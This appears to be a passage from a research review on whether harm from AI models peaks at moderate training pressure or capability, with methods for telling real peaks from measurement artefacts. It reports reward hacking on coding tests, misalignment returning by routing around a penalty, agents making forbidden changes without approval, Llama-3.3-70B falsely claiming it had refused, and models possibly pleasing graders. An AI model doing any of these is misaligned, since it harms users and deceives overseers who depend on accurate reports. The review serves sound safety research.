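Misalignment sometimes appeared before the model had mastered its task. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task. No checkpoint was both safe and at least 90% trained. Some of the 240 sentences concern human safety, so in this case the test partly measures the behaviour that the training data taught. The models' tendency to give false answers to general-knowledge questions was a better test of whether misalignment had spread, and it usually appeared late with the medical data too.

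Reducing the size of each training update had a similar effect to stopping early. With GPT-4o, whose intermediate checkpoints OpenAI doesn't release, the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. The alignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task. Weaker pressure reduced misalignment in both cases, but the runs on open models made only one pass through 5,400 examples, so they show misalignment rising and can't show whether it would later have fallen.

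In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) instead measure pressure by training loss, which falls as a model fits its training data more closely. They fine-tuned Qwen and Phi-4 models on several kinds of flawed data, including risky financial advice. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly with the logarithm of the fall in loss, with some fluctuations. If misalignment rises by a fixed amount each time the loss halves, a drop from 2 to 1 adds as much misalignment as a drop from 1 to 0.5.

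This result is compatible with the late onset in Schreiber and Goldstein's coding runs. Success on a task can level off while the loss keeps falling, because the loss also falls as the model becomes more confident in the training answers. Misalignment could then keep growing after the model appears to have learned everything useful. Zhang and colleagues also varied the learning-rate schedule, looking for runs that fitted the financial data equally well but stayed better aligned. The apparent differences in alignment shrank as they evaluated more answers, and no schedule really improved alignment at the same fit.

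Misalignment can return after developers have suppressed it. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) identified a small set of internal features in Llama-3.1-8B that could switch misaligned behaviour on or off. During fine-tuning, it penalised the model whenever training strengthened those features in the harmful direction. Across six kinds of bad advice and insecure code, a strong penalty cut misalignment by 93% on average and reduced performance on the target task by about 4%.

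Under prolonged fine-tuning, however, misaligned behaviour returned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence that the model avoided the penalty by using other features or layers that do a similar job. A safety check early in such a run would be misleading, as would one at step 20 of Wu and Tang's run, because in both cases an obstacle suppressed the behaviour only until further training overcame it.

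### When fewer harmful answers are a false improvement

A later fall in harmful answers could reflect damage to the model rather than recovery. Heavy fine-tuning can make a model repeat itself, produce fragments or answer a different question. Such a model gives fewer harmful answers because it gives fewer meaningful answers of any kind. Researchers who report only the share of all answers that a judge labels harmful could easily miss the difference.

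Here is an invented example, in which the same model ends up in one of two states after long training:

| Point in training | Harmful | Incoherent | Coherent and harmless | Harmful share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Middle | 30% | 10% | 60% | 33% |
| Late, if the model recovers | 12% | 10% | 78% | 13% |
| Late, if the model breaks down | 12% | 70% | 18% | 40% |

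The harmful share falls from 30% to 12% in both endings, so a graph of that column would show the same peak for each. In the first ending, coherent and harmless answers rise from 60% to 78%. In the second, they fall from 60% to 18%, and the answers that still make sense are more likely to be harmful than before.

Looking only at coherent answers helps, but it can also mislead, because the answers that remain coherent aren't a random sample. If long answers become incoherent first and also contain most of the harmful advice, the harmful share of coherent answers can fall even though the model's tendencies haven't improved. The most reliable evidence of recovery would be a rise in the share of all answers that are both coherent and harmless, with the model still able to do ordinary tasks.

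The fine-tuning studies partly allow for this. Zhang and colleagues have a separate judge prompt for coherence, but their analysis focuses on harmlessness and alignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu track incoherent answers and refusals alongside misalignment. With the strong penalty, incoherent answers rose by only 2.7 percentage points. That is far too little to explain a 93% reduction in misalignment, unless misalignment was rare to begin with, so the improvement was probably real while it lasted.

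For reward hacking, the equivalent check is whether the model can still write working code. Wu and Tang's fully trained Phi-4-mini had learned to cheat on LeetCode puzzles and solved almost none of them with the tests locked, but it kept most of its general coding ability. It solved 57.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short coding exercises, compared with 68.2% for the version trained without access to the tests.

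None of these studies reports a lasting decline in harm, so the question of recovery doesn't arise in practice. They show how harm grows, but not what would happen in much longer runs.

### Would less reinforcement learning help?

Some people argued in 2026 that current models hack because developers apply too much reinforcement learning. Training is most efficient on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, which the model usually fails. They say this pressure makes the model focus entirely on passing the grader, and gradually replaces its other values, such as honesty and care for users, with a fixation on finishing the task. They cite incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations. They propose training on tasks that a model solves about once in four attempts, and accepting a small loss of capability.

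The experiments support part of this. Wu and Tang's results show that a model can learn to hack when it rarely succeeds honestly, and arithmetic suggests that the proposed success rate would make a large difference. If a model solves a task honestly 1.5% of the time, 79% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct solution, so a hack in such a group is not compared with any honest success. At a success rate of 25%, only 1% of groups contain no correct solution.

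There is better evidence for making tasks easier than for training less. In Wu and Tang's runs on hard puzzles, successful hacking took over at around step 25 of 200. To avoid it, a developer would have had to stop training before the model had learned much. On the easier puzzles, Phi-4-mini stayed honest even though its run was no shorter. But Llama hacked on the same puzzles, so easier tasks don't always prevent hacking. What counts as easy depends on the model, and the right mix of tasks would have to change as the model improves.

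The incidents are weaker evidence. They show that heavily trained models can pursue a task in harmful ways, but none of these models was compared with a less-trained version of itself. Loopholes in the training tasks, the instructions given to the agents and their access to outside systems could all have contributed to this behaviour.

Critics have raised the practical objection that the persistence that makes models hack also makes them useful. One critic described asking a model how an obscure feature of a video game worked. When the model found no answer online, it downloaded the game's decompiled source code, working around a limit on requests, and read the code to find out. Developers are unlikely to give up that capability voluntarily, especially when their competitors keep it.

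One could also accept the diagnosis but argue that task difficulty is secondary. On this view, models get most of their human-like restraint from imitating human text, and any reinforcement learning for capability gradually weakens it by rewarding whatever raises the score. Easier tasks would only slow this process. If so, harm should rise steadily with total training. The hacking rate on easy puzzles was nearly flat between 400 and 800 steps, which is mild evidence against a simple version of that prediction, though a result from one small model on one kind of task isn't conclusive.

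Easier tasks may also teach less, so a developer may need more of them. Suppose each hard task adds 10 units of capability and 100 units of misalignment, while each easy task adds 1 unit of each. A developer who wants 10,000 units of capability could use 1,000 hard tasks, adding 100,000 units of misalignment, or 10,000 easy ones, adding 10,000. But if each easy task added 20 units of misalignment, the easy tasks would add 200,000 in total, twice as much as the hard ones. The case for easier training therefore depends on how much misalignment comes with each unit of capability, which these experiments don't measure.

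## Are mid-capability models more hazardous than weaker and stronger ones?

Mid-capability models are sometimes more hazardous than weaker and stronger ones, but only on particular tasks. In other tests, harm rises with capability, falls with it or hardly changes. Harm is most likely to peak at middling capability when models learn a shortcut before they learn the task itself, so the same model can be at the peak on one task and past it on another. Most of this evidence comes from comparing models of different sizes, so it concerns capability more than optimisation pressure.

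### Inverse and U-shaped scaling

Larger language models do better on most tasks. When they do worse, researchers call it inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find examples. Entrants submitted 99 tasks, and 11 won prizes because larger models seemed to do reliably worse on them. In one, the prompt asked for a quote ending in the word "heavy" and began it with "Absence makes the heart grow". Larger models were more likely to finish the familiar saying with "fonder". The organisers had people check the answers, since an entrant could produce inverse scaling by mislabelling easy questions.

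Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the 11 tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models, before the contest's full write-up appeared. The largest PaLM had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Accuracy fell with model size and then rose on six tasks. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and accuracy on the last one rose throughout.

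Accuracy on those six tasks was U-shaped, so mid-sized models made the most mistakes. But the recovery was often weak, and on several tasks the largest PaLM did about as badly as the smallest, or worse. Wei and colleagues tested only four sizes, so an upturn could depend on the largest model alone.

### The distractor account

One contest task added "not" to ordinary quiz questions, as in "A beagle is not a type of ___?", with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models can't handle the format, so they answer at random and get about half the questions right. Medium models can identify a beagle as a dog but fail to account for the "not", so they confidently choose "dog" and do worse than chance. A large enough model should account for the "not" and choose "pigeon". Answering the question as if the "not" weren't there is the distractor task, an easier task that a model may perform instead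 of the intended one.

McKenzie and colleagues saw the first two stages in most model families and suggested that a third might follow. Wei and colleagues offered the same explanation for PaLM's recovery, but called it "speculative" and did not test it.

*Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3 models on negated questions. It separately measured how well the models answered the original questions and how well they could tell a negated question from the original. The first skill improved roughly in a straight line with model size, while the second stayed poor up to some size and then improved quickly.

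A simple formula shows how the two skills combine. Let a be the model's accuracy on the original questions and s the chance that it notices the negation. If it gives its usual answer when it misses the "not" and the opposite answer when it notices, then

accuracy on negated questions = s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − a)

With invented figures:

| Model | Accuracy on original questions (a) | Chance of noticing "not" (s) | Accuracy on negated questions |
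|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 26% |
| Large | 95% | 90% | 86% |

Accuracy on negated questions falls below chance whenever a model would answer the same questions without the negation better than chance, but accounts for the negation less than half the time. Under these conditions, improving the model's accuracy on the questions without the negation lowers its accuracy on the negated ones.

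The trend depends on the prompt as well as the model. GPT-3's accuracy fell with size when the prompt was a bare question, fell and then rose when it included a hint, and rose throughout when it included worked examples that spelled out the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger prompts let smaller models handle the negation. Accuracy only falls with size if no model in the family handles the negation, and only rises if they all do.

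This is decent support for the account on one task, though somewhat weaker than it looks. The researchers drew their 100 test questions from sets where larger models clearly did better on the original versions. That choice partly explains the rise in a, but not the sudden rise in s.

Related evidence comes from *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), which groups the questions in six datasets by difficulty. As models got larger, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, dipped and then rose steadily. The dip therefore comes at different model sizes for different questions, even within one dataset. The study did not include a search for a distractor task in each case, so its results don't explain why.

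Newer models avoid at least some of these failures. One prize task tested a simple logical rule: if having a pet would mean having a dog, someone with no dog has no pet. In most of the contest's model families, accuracy fell from near 100% to near zero as model size increased. When *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reran the task on newer reasoning models, all of them scored above 98%. That study varied reasoning length rather than model size, so it shows that performance recovered but not how it changes with size.

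Another prize task told models to repeat or capitalise some sentences and to ignore any instructions inside them. Models got better at this until they were good at copying, then got worse as they began to obey the embedded commands. Following instructions is a skill that developers want, but here it was the distractor, and the worst results came from large models given extra training of the kind that improves it. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports inverse scaling on a similar weakness, in which models act on stray editorial comments and other leftovers in text that they should only process. Distractors can still mislead stronger models, including some distractors that don't affect weaker ones.

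### A danger band in delegation

The most direct evidence that mid-capability models are more hazardous than weaker and stronger ones comes from *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026), which studies AI agents that hand part of a job to a sub-agent. The sub-agent often receives all of its parent agent's notes, including conclusions that the parent has since corrected.

In one of the two artificial tasks, the sub-agent is given a list of purchases and has to name the category with the highest total. Suppose the list has groceries at $40 and $30, and dining at $50, $25 and $40, so dining leads by $115 to $70. A correct note lists dining as the highest category, while a stale note still lists groceries, which led before the later dining bills arrived. The other task asks for a count instead of a sum. In both tasks, the sub-agent has enough evidence to work out the answer without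 the notes.

Hu and Ramachandran compared three conditions: no notes, the correct note alone, and the correct note followed by up to 32 copies of the stale one. Their measure of net harm is accuracy with all the notes minus accuracy with none. Despite the name, a negative value means that inheriting the notes did damage. These are the results for Qwen3 models with 32 stale copies:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy with no notes | Accuracy with correct note only | Accuracy with correct and stale notes | Net effect of inheriting everything |
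|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | 82% | 53% | 0.00 |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | 97% | 47% | −0.19 |
| 4 billion | 82% | 100% | 97% | +0.15 |
| 8 billion | 85% | 100% | 98% | +0.13 |
| 14 billion | 80% | 100% | 100% | +0.20 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 12 to 25). Its net effect was 19 points lower than the 0.6-billion model's (interval 12 to 26) and 34 points lower than the 4-billion model's (26 to 42), so the dip is very unlikely to be due to chance.

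The meaning of the dip is less clear, because the measure compares each model's score with the notes to its own score without them. Of the 19-point gap between the two smallest models, 13 points arise because the 1.7-billion model scored higher without the notes, and only 6 because it scored lower with them. The smallest model was hardly safe, since it chose the stale answer 45% of the time, compared with 51% for the 1.7-billion model and 3% or less for the larger ones.

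With 16 stale copies, the 1.7-billion-parameter model gave more correct answers than the smallest model, 58% against 49%. With four or fewer, inheriting everything helped the 1.7-billion-parameter model overall. Judged by error rate, the two small models were unreliable and the three larger ones were reliable. The error rate peaked in the middle of the size range only at the heaviest dose of stale copies.

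The content of the stale notes causes the harm. On a smaller sample, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 33 points higher with the correct note and 32 pieces of neutral filler than with no notes. When stale copies of the same length replaced the filler, it scored 15 points lower than with no notes. When the stale notes came before the correct one, the harm disappeared and the model gained 14 points. Letting the model reason before answering did not help.

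### How the band moves with difficulty

Hu and Ramachandran then varied the difficulty of the counting task over eight levels. Four of them show the pattern in the net effect of inheriting all the notes:

| Difficulty | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | −0.13 | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Medium | −0.03 | −0.12 | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| Hard | +0.02 | −0.03 | +0.14 | +0.07 |
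| Very hard | +0.07 | +0.08 | +0.39 | +0.27 |

Only some rows have a clear dip in the middle. On the easiest problems, the notes harmed both small models about equally, which looks more like a capability threshold above which models are robust than a band of vulnerable mid-capability models. On the very hard problems, the notes harmed no model, because the models did so badly without notes that even mixed ones helped.

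In the sweep, larger models were also more robust than smaller ones that were about as accurate without notes. At a difficulty where both models got about 86% right without notes, the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 9 points from inheriting everything, while the 4-billion model gained 14. Where both got about 70% right, the 1.7-billion model lost 12 points and the 8-billion model gained 27.

Llama models showed a similar threshold but no band. The 8-billion-parameter model withstood the stale notes at every level of the counting task. The 3-billion model had a borderline loss of 3 points on the easiest problems. The 1-billion model lost up to 10 points, but its losses are hard to interpret because it answered only 14% to 20% of questions correctly without notes. On a harder version of the spending task, even the 8-billion Llama lost 14 points.

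In a more realistic version, the parent model wrote its own notes, summarising the spending before it saw the last bills and then correcting itself. The 1.7-billion model now lost 43 points with 32 copies, and the harm was significant from the first copy. The 0.6-billion model again showed almost no effect, but this is weak evidence, because as a parent it wrote the intended wrong conclusion followed by a correction in only 5% of cases. Among cases with that sequence, the 1.7-billion model lost 26 points and the two larger models gained 13 and 14.

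The result most at odds with a danger band comes from removing the correct note and leaving only the stale ones. Every model then followed the stale notes. Accuracy fell by 33 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 64 for the 1.7-billion, 75 for the 4-billion and 78 for the 8-billion, so on this measure harm increased with model size across the whole range. In the main experiment, the larger models had been picking the better of two notes, not recalculating the totals, and that works only when one of the notes is correct.

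The study has other limits. The dip comes almost entirely from the spending task, where the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 38 points; it lost none on counting at the default difficulty. No model lost accuracy overall on two established question-answering datasets, MuSiQue and HotpotQA. HotpotQA answers can usually be read directly from the text, so a note saves no work. On MuSiQue, the small models did so badly alone that they had little accuracy to lose. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. The study measures mistakes by models that were not being optimised for a score, so it is evidence about reliability rather than reward hacking or deception.

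The practical remedy, passing on only the correct note, doesn't require finding the band. It raised average accuracy by 21 points on the artificial tasks, 10 on MuSiQue and 7 on HotpotQA, but it assumes that someone knows which note is correct. Withholding all notes from models with less than 74% accuracy raised average accuracy by 5 points on the artificial tasks but lowered it by 5 points on MuSiQue.

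### When stronger agents find better exploits

If extra capability mainly helps a model find exploits, we shouldn't expect harm to peak at mid-level capability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings: traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. On five of the nine rewards, larger networks got lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden and came with a visible change in behaviour.

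In one traffic setting, the agent controls cars joining a highway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the traffic behind them, while larger ones learned to stop permanently on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges at 25 metres per second and slows the others from 30 to 28, the average speed is 27.9. If it never merges, the average is 28.6. Stopping scores higher, so we should expect an agent that is better at raising average speed to stop.

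The highest-scoring behaviour decides the outcome, as in best-of-n sampling, so more capability would not stop the agent from using the exploit. A stronger agent could still avoid it if it had a goal besides a high score, but Pan and colleagues trained their agents on the score alone.

Larger networks were not always worse. In a version of the Atari game, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks generally flew better and survived longer, which also raised the game score, but some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where nothing could hit it.

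### One set of models, opposite trends

The relationship between capability and harm can also change direction between similar tasks. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. Half the users wanted approval for a bad idea, such as smoking to stay thin, or for their political views. The rest were open to sound advice or other opinions. The researchers measured harm by how much more a model indulged the first group than the second.

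They used three settings and measured the rank correlation between size and harm, which runs from −1 (larger models always less harmful) to +1 (always more harmful):

| Setting | Correlation between model size and harm |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 |
| General chatbot giving personal advice | +0.81 |
| General chatbot discussing politics | +0.72 |

The first two settings are similar, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step to find what reversed the trend. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. The results came close to those in the therapy setting only after they also stated the user's vulnerability outright and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit reasons for caution but are also better at spotting and exploiting users who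 are seeking approval.

Size itself doesn't seem to provide the protection. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, while 7-billion-parameter chat models showed little or no harm. Differences in training, rather than size, could also explain why emergent misalignment was most consistent in very large models.

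In the therapy results, harm may also peak at a mid-sized model. Among the five Qwen1.5 models, the one with 4 billion parameters showed no extra harm in the first half of training. Its harm then rose sharply and ended above that of the two smaller models, while the two larger ones stayed much lower. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that safety training restrained the model at first and that, once this restraint failed, the model could exploit users better than the smaller ones could.

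A correlation can't reveal such a peak. The rank correlation between size and harm is still between −0.5 and −0.7 if the 4-billion-parameter model is the most harmful, followed by the two smaller models and then the two larger ones. The peak comes from one model in one setting, averaged over three runs, so it is a reason to look for peaks within model families, but it doesn't show that they are common.

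### Recent tests of larger models

Newer benchmarks also show no consistent trend with model size. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports unsafe answers from Google's Gemma-3 models at rates of 6.2% with 1 billion parameters, 8.6% with 4 billion, 15.6% with 12 billion and 14.5% with 27 billion. The 12-billion model has the highest rate, but the 1.1-point drop from there to the largest model is weak evidence of a peak. When asked how to exploit a teammate's guilt, the smallest model refused, whereas the largest gave a strong disclaimer and then step-by-step instructions. In *StereoTales* (2026), a study of harmful stereotypes, the median counts were essentially flat, at 34 for small models, 30 for medium and 33 for large.

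In recent tests, more capable models have mostly done less reward hacking, but they still do some. Zhao and colleagues found that coding agents with more general knowledge had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests. On *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, models that solved more problems also hacked less, although o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more often on a set of nine ambiguous problems. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, larger models hacked less, but a 32-billion-parameter model still hacked 11.9% of the time under the most favourable conditions.

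These results may show only the falling side of a peak. Even Zhao and colleagues' weaker agents passed almost all the visible tests, so they could already score highly without building working software. A model too weak to pass the visible tests would also have a small gap, because it would fail both sets of tests.

### When to expect a peak

The distractor account can be turned into a rough prediction. Suppose a model does the intended task whenever it can, takes a harmful shortcut if it can manage only that, and otherwise fails harmlessly. If the two abilities are independent, then

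chance of harm = chance it can do the shortcut × (1 − chance it can do the task)

Suppose also that each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of being able to do either one by e, about 2.7. If models reach a 50% chance of managing the shortcut g units before they reach a 50% chance of managing the task, harm peaks halfway between those points, at

peak chance of harm = (1/(1 + e^(−g/2)))²

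When the shortcut becomes learnable four units before the task, the peak is 78%. It falls to 25% when both become learnable together, and to 1.4% when the task becomes learnable four units before the shortcut. There is always a peak in this model, but it is large only if the shortcut is learnable well before the task.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that models prefer the intended task. The assumption is plausible for negation, since a model that notices the negation has no reason to keep answering the wrong question. In reinforcement learning, however, a model that can do the task may still hack if both earn the same reward. Harm could then stay high past the point where it falls in this calculation.

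Making the task harder increases g if the shortcut gets no harder. For example, a model might be six units past the point where it has a 50% chance of managing the shortcut. If the 50% point for the task is four units past the one for the shortcut, the model's chance of harm is 12%. If a harder version of the task moves that distance to six units, the same model is mid-capability for the task, and its chance of harm rises to 50%.

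*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) provides some evidence that models hack more as tasks get harder. It gave five models games with built-in loopholes and made the games harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. In most combinations of model and game, the hacking rate rose with every increase in difficulty. *EvilGenie* found less hacking by stronger models, but cautions that their hacking may have moved to harder tasks rather than declined.

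On a very hard task, a model can behave like a weaker one and look safe because it can't manage the harmful route either. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?*, found that some agents seemed safer on more complex harmful tasks because they couldn't carry them out.

Stronger models may also discover better shortcuts. Suppose that models reach a 50% chance of managing a second, more sophisticated exploit at eight units of capability, and that it scores higher than honest work, so any model that can use it does. With the first shortcut at zero and the task at four, the chance of harm is:

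| Capability | First shortcut only | With the later, better shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 12% |
| 0 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 78% | 78% |
| 4 | 49% | 50% |
| 6 | 12% | 22% |
| 8 | 2% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 88% |

Both columns show a real peak at two units, but in the second column the strongest model is the most dangerous. A developer who tested models only up to six units would see harm fall from 78% to 22% and might reasonably expect the next model to be even safer.

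## How can a real harm peak be told from a measurement artefact?

A harm peak is convincing when measured misbehaviour clearly rises and then clearly falls as optimisation pressure increases, and when the fall is not just a drop in detection. Showing the rise and fall is a matter of experimental design and statistics. It is harder to check that the misbehaviour itself declined, because a model that hides it can produce the same graph as one that has stopped.

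### Designing the experiment

With only three levels of pressure, one odd result at the middle level is enough to create a peak. Testing five or more levels, with at least two on each side of the suspected peak, is much more reliable. But even with five levels, if the true rate of harm is the same at all of them, one of the three middle levels will have the highest measured rate 60% of the time by chance, ignoring ties.

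Each level also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because answers from the same trained model share its quirks. Let ρ be the share of the variation in answers that lies between runs. With m answers from each run, the total number of answers is worth only

total / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With five runs per level, 100 answers from each and ρ = 0.05, the 500 answers carry as much information as 84 independent ones. More runs help far more than more answers per run. Deng and colleagues found that the onset of hacking varied a lot between repeated runs of the same recipe, so a peak from a single run could easily be a quirk of its seed.

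The systems should come from one model family and differ only in pressure. Researchers should choose their measure of pressure before they see the results, because choosing it afterwards gives them extra chances to find a peak. A harm score that compares each model with its own baseline can also dip because the baseline moved, as partly happened in the delegation study.

### Why a bend is not a peak

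Researchers often look for a hump by fitting a quadratic curve, y = a + bx + cx², and checking whether c differs significantly from zero. A significant c shows only that the relationship bends. A rate that climbs steeply and then levels off also bends, but a quadratic can't level off, so it has to turn down. In this invented example, the cheating rate rises to 12% and stays there:

| Level of pressure | Actual cheating rate | Best-fitting quadratic |
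|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 12% | 12.2% |
| 4 | 12% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 12% | 11.4% |

The fitted curve peaks just before level 4 and then falls, although the actual rate never falls. With 1,000 independent answers at each level, c would be more than five standard errors from zero.

Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, reports that under realistic conditions the quadratic test can detect a hump in a logarithmic relationship every time, even though a logarithm always rises. Under other plausible conditions, the test misses a real hump no matter how large the sample is.

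A more recent case is the claim that people are most creative when they use AI moderately. In one of the supporting studies, 188 workers rated their own AI use, their supervisors rated their creativity, and the quadratic term was significant. Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, reanalysed the data and found no good evidence that creativity fell at high use. About 38% of the workers were at the very bottom of the scale, where creativity rose steeply with use, and fewer than 10% were at the top. The curve bent to fit the crowded lower end, and this alone pushed it down at the upper end. When he removed the lowest users, the downturn disappeared. Training studies could easily have the same problem if researchers save many checkpoints early in a run, when behaviour changes fast, and few later.

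### The two-lines test

Simonsohn's alternative, set out in full in the 2018 article *Two Lines*, fits one straight line to the low values of x and another to the high values. A peak counts only if the first line slopes up, the second slopes down, and each slope is significant on its own. In the table above, the second line would be flat or nearly flat, so the test would correctly find no peak. The lines need not match the true shape of the curve, because each only estimates the average slope over its range. They also need not meet, and forcing them to meet can produce many false peaks.

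Choosing where to split the data is the difficult part. The R function *twolines* fits a smooth curve and finds its most extreme interior point. It then adjusts the split with Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure, which strengthens the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. In his simulations, this procedure detected more real humps than the other splitting methods he tried. Adding a third line for a flat middle section made the test much weaker.

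Yair Heller, a reader, found a case in which the original version of the test reported false humps about 20% of the time, because the data were noisier in one stretch than in the other. Simonsohn fixed this with robust standard errors, which don't assume equal noise throughout. Studies of harm almost always need this correction, because the variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on its rate. The variance is 0.020 at a rate of 2% and 0.106 at a rate of 12%.

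The statistician Andrew Gelman, who passed on Heller's message, wrote in *Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)* (2017) that he doesn't accept the hypothesis-testing framework behind the method. Researchers who share that doubt can still study peaks by measuring the two opposing effects separately. For a coding model, these might be how quickly it learns to cheat and how quickly honest solutions replace the cheats. Both rates are worth knowing even if the combined effect never declines.

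The test is also hard to apply to grouped data. *The Link Between Age and Partner Preferences in a Large, International Sample* used it to show that the importance women gave to a partner's wish for children rose until age 30 and then fell, with both slopes significant. But the paper could not combine the test with a model that allowed for differences between countries. The same problem arises when answers are grouped by training run. A simple solution is to calculate one rate of harm for each run and treat the runs as data points.

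### How many runs does it take?

Suppose harm occurs in 5% of runs at weak pressure and 10% at moderate pressure, where a run means one independent trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)²

runs at each level, which is about 430. The number grows quickly as harm becomes rarer:

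| Lower rate of harm | Higher rate of harm | Runs needed at each level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 |

To show a peak, a study must detect both a rise and a fall. If the rate returns to 5% at strong pressure, 430 runs at each of the three levels give only about a 70% chance of detecting both. An 80% chance requires roughly 520 runs per level.

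Many experiments are much smaller. One group of Khattar and colleagues' robot tasks had 50 runs at each level, so the harm rate would have to rise from 5% to roughly 24% for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If they pick out the level with the highest rate after seeing the data, they will usually overestimate the peak. New runs at the same levels would show how much of the peak was due to chance.

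### Intermittent harm and single audits

Safety evaluations of AI agents sometimes run each task only once. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested how much harm this misses by running nine models in simulated customer-service and IT-support software, for 2,128 runs. Each run started with a fresh database, and a program later compared it with its original state to find unauthorised changes that could not be undone. In the main task, an agent needed a review board's approval before making a change, and the correct behaviour was to stop without making it.

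Every family of models did damage on that task in at least some runs, but no model did damage in every run of any task. Among the 13 combinations of model and task that produced damage in the development set, an average of 80% of runs did no damage. For the models that Khurdi had held back for confirmation, the average was 57.5%, but it covers only five combinations, fewer than the minimum of eight that Khurdi had set in advance.

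Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage on the approval task in 5 of 32 runs. An audit of one run would miss this 84% of the time, and an auditor would need about 18 runs to bring the chance of seeing no damage below 5%. Small samples also gave unstable rates. Qwen3-32B did damage on the same task in 3 of 8 pilot runs (38%) but only 1 of 16 later runs (6%). If those figures had come from two successive checkpoints, they would have looked like a steep decline.

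An audit that runs a task once at each level of pressure can show a false peak or miss a real one. Suppose the true rate of damage is 16% at weak, moderate and strong pressure. There is an 11% chance that only the moderate-pressure run does damage, which would look like a peak. If there is a real peak, with true rates of 5%, 16% and 5%, the chance of that result is 14%, so the audit hardly distinguishes the two cases.

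The problem may grow as models improve. The smallest model did damage on 7 of the 20 tasks, while each of the four most capable did damage on only one, though these models also differ in family and training. The remaining damage was still intermittent. Khurdi designed the tasks to produce damage at intermediate rates, so the figures don't measure how often agents cause damage in ordinary work.

### When harm becomes harder to see

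Even a very large experiment measures only the harm that someone or something detects. Leaving false alarms aside,

detected rate = actual rate × chance of detection

With invented figures:

| Pressure | Actual rate of harm | Chance of detection | Detected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Moderate | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| Strong | 25% | 20% | 5% |

The detected rate has a clear peak, and with enough runs both the rise and the fall would be statistically significant, but actual harm rises throughout. The detected rate falls because a smaller share of the harm is detected at high pressure. This is the most serious rival explanation for a fall at high pressure, and no statistical test on the detected rate can rule it out. Loss of coherence can also make harm appear to fall, but it is easier to spot because it usually damages ordinary performance too.

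In 12 of 16 runs on Khurdi's approval task, Llama-3.3-70B made the forbidden change but declared that it had refused. Anyone grading the transcripts would have counted those runs as safe. The software's automatic check also missed damage, because it looked at only a couple of fields in the database. Of 58 damaging runs on this task, 21 left the status of the change alone and altered something else, and the check passed all 21. False refusals were much rarer in the other models, so Khurdi dropped a planned claim that agents in general disguise damage this way.

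Checking outcomes directly helps. So does reviewing a random sample of the outputs that a monitor has passed at each level of pressure. In the invented example, 200 unflagged outputs would contain about one harmful output at weak pressure and about 42 at strong pressure. The review works only if the reviewers can recognise harm that the monitor missed.

### Behaviour that depends on the grader

A model may also behave well only because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reports on its *Scheming research* page that visible misbehaviour is falling in the most advanced models. These models may be becoming aligned, or they may just be getting better at pleasing graders. Apollo studied this question with OpenAI in July 2026.

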